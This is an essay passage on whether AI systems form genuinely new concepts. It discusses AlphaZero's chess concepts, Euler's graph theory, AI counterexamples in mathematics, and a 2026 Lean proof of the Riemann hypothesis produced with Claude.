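Like the researchers who study features in language models, they treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity. To score a position on a direction, one multiplies each number in the activity by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. A direction could represent the reason for a plan if it met this condition:

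score on the best line ≥ score on the inferior line, at every step

Suppose that the activity consists of only two numbers. With invented values, three steps might look like this:

| Step | Best line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (6, 1) | (3, 4) | (3, −3) |

The direction (1, 0) counts only the first number. The best line is ahead by 1, 2 and 3 in this direction, so the first number may stand for something AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. (0, 1) fails the condition because the best line is behind at steps 1 and 3. Schut and colleagues reversed the condition for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also preferred directions with few non-zero numbers, to exclude irrelevant information.

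One of the layers they searched has 16,384 numbers, so a direction can easily fit a single position and mean nothing elsewhere. Schut and colleagues therefore narrowed the search in three ways:

1. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, a difference at which the stronger player scores about 61%. This favoured concepts that AlphaZero had learned late.
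2. They tested whether each concept could help another player. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

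Fewer than 2% of the concepts that entered the second step remained after the third. The pupil learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's positions helped the pupil more than training on random positions did, even when it was tested on random positions, so what it learned was useful beyond the concept's own examples.

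The test of novelty is weaker because it shows only that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that seldom comes up in play. Schut and colleagues accept that any complex chess concept will be related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found another sign that chess networks depart from human ideas. In a network that plays at grandmaster level, early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Human concepts are therefore harder to find in the deeper layers, but this doesn't show that new concepts have replaced them.

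### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied them with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

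| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws out a pawn move that exposes Black's king. White can then give up the queen, usually worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

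The study is too small to show how well people in general can learn such concepts. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. The reported standard error also looks too small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the variation in the grandmasters' gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The results still suggest a real improvement, though less strongly.

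A bigger problem is that the grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves after seeing several of AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. They controlled for general learning in the test with the AI pupil by also training it on random positions. Having some of the grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero moves would have provided a similar comparison and helped to settle the matter.

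It is also debatable whether the concepts are new. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, and Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero combines and applies them in new ways. They concede that it is not obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. AlphaZero probably has useful ways of grouping positions that people had not noticed, and people can learn to use at least some of them. But a grandmaster who plays the right move more often may still be unable to say what the concept is.

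### A definition that opened a field

In mathematics, a new concept usually comes with a definition that others can use. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives the example of Leonhard Euler and the bridges of Königsberg. The city had four land areas and seven bridges, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Trying routes one by one helped little, because people could learn almost nothing about the other routes from one that failed.

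Euler counted the bridges that met at each area. A walker who enters an area must leave it by another bridge, so every area except the start and the end of the walk needs an even number of bridges. Königsberg's four areas had 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges. All four numbers are odd, and at most two can be, so the walk is impossible.

Mathematicians now call the areas vertices, the bridges edges, and the whole arrangement a graph. The definition let them ask questions that had nothing to do with walks. If someone draws a connected graph on a sphere without crossing edges, for instance, the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and regions or faces (F) always satisfy

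V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The same calculation gives 0 for a graph that divides a doughnut-shaped surface into simple patches, so counting can show whether a surface has a hole. This observation helped start the field of topology, and graphs later became the basis of Google's method for ranking web pages.

Asvin G. distinguishes between implicit concepts, which change where a solver looks first, and explicit concepts, which make new steps possible. A chess player's sense of danger is implicit, because it changes which legal moves seem worth considering but not which moves are legal. Euler's concept of a vertex was explicit, because nobody could count odd vertices without it. By this standard, AlphaZero's concepts are implicit, because they guide it through a fixed set of moves, whereas a mathematician can add new moves.

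### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, asking how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of 1, an inner point has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 1. Four of them are five steps away along a grid line. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four at right angles to it, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5².

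Finer grids give even more pairs, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In formal terms, for every ε above zero and every large enough n,

number of unit distances among n points ≤ n^(1 + ε)

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by finding arrangements that exceed the limit for some fixed ε, however large n becomes. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes the result as a new application of known ideas. Most mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture because they thought the grid was close to the best arrangement. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory. According to the essay, an expert in that field would probably have found the counterexample if they had looked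 for one, but had no particular reason to look.

This suggests that the model combined existing concepts instead of forming a new one. It is still good evidence that the model drew an analogy between distant subjects, since nobody had pointed out that algebraic number theory would help. Whether the new combinations will be useful elsewhere depends on later work.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomials, such as

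(x, y) → (x + y², y)

Another polynomial map undoes this one by subtracting y² from the first coordinate. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. Here it is 1 everywhere:

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. By July 2026, a counterexample from Anthropic's model Fable had disproved it in three or more dimensions.

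A counterexample of this kind is easy to check by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that verification is very quick but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. The essay on Schneier's site suggests that the model combined learned intuition with extensive search.

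That intuition may include an implicit concept, a sense of which polynomials are worth trying. But the counterexample requires no new definition, and a correct formula doesn't show how the model found it. People could still form a new concept from the map if they work out why it has this property and find a whole family of similar maps, though the model would then have supplied only the example.

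### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the number of primes up to x is roughly x / ln x. For a million, this gives about 72,400, while the actual number is 78,498. Bernhard Riemann related the primes to the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

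Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers and conjectured in 1859 that, apart from well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, estimates of the number of primes can be about as accurate as anyone could hope. Asvin G. points out that the zeta function was a great conceptual advance because it turned a question about counting primes into one about where a function equals zero.

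On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), it has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and came with a four-page note instead of a paper. Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran the checks and found that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms.

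The main idea seems to come from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones separately. If the polynomial has a tenfold zero at every point one wants to count, as (x − 3)¹⁰ has at 3, then there can be at most ten such points:

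number of points ≤ degree / multiplicity = 100 / 10 = 10

Multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated, makes the limit so strict. Mathematicians can detect it by differentiating the polynomial, but they cannot differentiate whole numbers, so it was unclear how to use the method for ordinary primes. In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains that the proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of primes and their powers up to X, which would mean 1,000 lifts for X = 1,000,000.

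Stepanov's method and theta lifts already existed, and Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results that the Lean proof uses. But using a long chain of lifts in place of multiplicity appears to be new. It fits Asvin G.'s description of an explicit concept fairly well, since it lets mathematicians take a step that they previously could not take with whole numbers. The same proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, and Alpöge expects to extend it further.

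It is less clear whether the machine deserves the credit. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting by analogy with a simpler one, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline starts with an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November, so another company's AI had contributed too. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises the human guidance and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Marcus has not studied the mathematics, but the announcement supports his account of how the work began. If the chain of lifts is a new concept, Alpöge and Claude formed it together.

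Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move with which the program AlphaGo astonished Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol. The proof was also a surprise, since few people expected one so soon. But AlphaGo chose its move without a human partner, so Move 37 is a better example of a machine finding an unfamiliar idea by itself.

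### The sceptics of August 2026

Two of the clearest arguments that AI lacked conceptual creativity predate the Riemann proof. The essay on Schneier's site, apparently from August 2026, divides the famous AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Its writers had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. But they considered recombining ideas a real form of creativity, and they expected machines to develop new theories before long.

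The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports an argument published on 12 August by Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998. He called the recent results extraordinarily impressive and accepted that language models can prove difficult statements, but said their most celebrated results had almost all been counterexamples or other examples, such as a long-sought type of mathematical group. A system can search for an example until one works, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

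Gowers thought that models mainly lacked what he called a nose, the sense of whether an approach is working. He often read in GPT-5.6 Pro's replies that it had reduced a problem to a narrower question. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He suggested that models learn little about abandoning bad approaches because published proofs leave out failed attempts. A very fast system also has less reason to learn this, because it has time for more failed attempts.

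Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about infinitely many zeros, so Gowers's observation about counterexamples was out of date three months later. His point about having a nose for promising directions is harder to test. Alpöge chose the analogy with the simpler setting, so the proof does not show that Claude could have picked that direction from all the others. But Claude did suggest the length of the chain, which was an important judgement about what would work.

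Gowers also said he would accept that a model had cleared the hurdle if it found a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem in combinatorics, which used a method unlike anything he had considered trying. The Riemann proof may meet this standard, but its descent from Stepanov's method counts against it. Gowers also noticed that an AI result often amazes experts at first, but they then find that a specialist could have reached it with a small hint. Two weeks after the Riemann proof, it was too early to know whether they would say the same about it.

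The proof therefore does not clearly refute the essay's claim about conceptual frameworks. It is far longer than the results considered in the essay, but a proof's length does not show how much new theory it contains. Euler's argument takes only a paragraph, yet it opened a field, and a million-line proof could be mostly routine calculation. The claim's standing depends on whether the chain of lifts turns out to be one ingenious step or the start of a theory with its own questions.

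### Reading a proof that no person wrote

Checking the Riemann proof and understanding it are separate tasks. Fukui, a psychiatrist who has used Lean and AI on a mathematical problem, argues that Lean's kernel now determines whether a proof is correct, while people still have to choose the statement to prove and work out why it is true. William Thurston similarly wrote in the 1990s that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. If he was right, a certified proof that nobody understands establishes the theorem but leaves the mathematics unfinished.

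Asvin G. had already imagined a nearly identical situation, in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 pages of Lean, but the proof reveals no structure and introduces no reusable idea. The real proof was much longer than the imaginary one, but it already looks more illuminating, because Alpöge could name its main ideas and connect them with Stepanov's.

The proof also became shorter quickly. Fukui reports that a compact version of 112,827 lines appeared on 25 November, about 150 times shorter than the original. For comparison, the 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem checked 1,482 arrangements, and mathematicians took until 1997 to reduce that number to 633. Marcus had complained on 22 November that the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages and was hardly elegant, but the shortening shows that most of that length was not essential.

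But a shorter proof is not necessarily clear. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. AI agents also produced a commentary on each part of the compact version, which no human had refereed when Fukui wrote. Mathematicians are keen to learn more. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a lecture in Cambridge on 1 December.

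Some of the difficulty of understanding AI proofs may come from how AI systems write them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) collects complaints from mathematicians that AI proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. It compares AI and human proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* and describes a distinctive AI style. Difficulty alone is not evidence of a new idea, because a proof may be hard to read even if it only presents familiar concepts in an awkward order.

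A deeper reason may be that machines need new concepts less than people do. In Asvin G.'s view, people invent concepts because they can keep only a few things in mind and cannot follow very long calculations. A good definition makes the remaining work short enough for a human. A machine that can examine thousands of cases might prove a theorem without the concept a person would have needed. This would show that it relies more on calculation than a person does, not necessarily that it is unable to abstract.

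### Three ways for machines to make concepts

Asvin G. suggests three ways for machines to create explicit concepts. One is to find a structure that recurs in proofs and define it, so that later proofs can refer to it. The compact Riemann proof may contain such concepts, but deleting repetition and unnecessary steps can also shorten code a great deal. To find out, mathematicians would have to see which of the proof's definitions help them in other proofs.

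Another way is to extract concepts that a network already uses and put them into words. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero but taught them through examples because they had no adequate descriptions. They note that a truly new concept may need a new word. A named concept is easier to share and to combine with others, as Euler's was, so the chess concepts will probably remain less useful until someone can describe them.

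The most ambitious way is to invent whole frameworks and judge them by how much mathematics they make possible. Asvin G. compares this with Alexander Grothendieck's schemes, which gave algebraic geometry a new foundation. Neither counterexample does anything similar, and it is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof will.

Asvin G. also claims that a language model's concepts stay fixed during a single episode of reasoning, so it cannot do what Euler did and create a concept while working on a problem. This now seems too strong, because GPT-6 Astra made up names and rules for the parts of an unfamiliar game and then planned with them, although its weights did not change. Its concept of a "hub" was modest and probably built from familiar ideas about shape and direction, but the model created it because the game required it.

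The test Schut and colleagues used on their AI pupil could be adapted to mathematics. Researchers could explain the chain of theta lifts to one group of mathematicians or models, give a comparison group equally advanced but unrelated material, and set both groups problems from other parts of number theory. If the first group did better, the idea would be useful beyond the original proof, whether it came mainly from Alpöge or from Claude.
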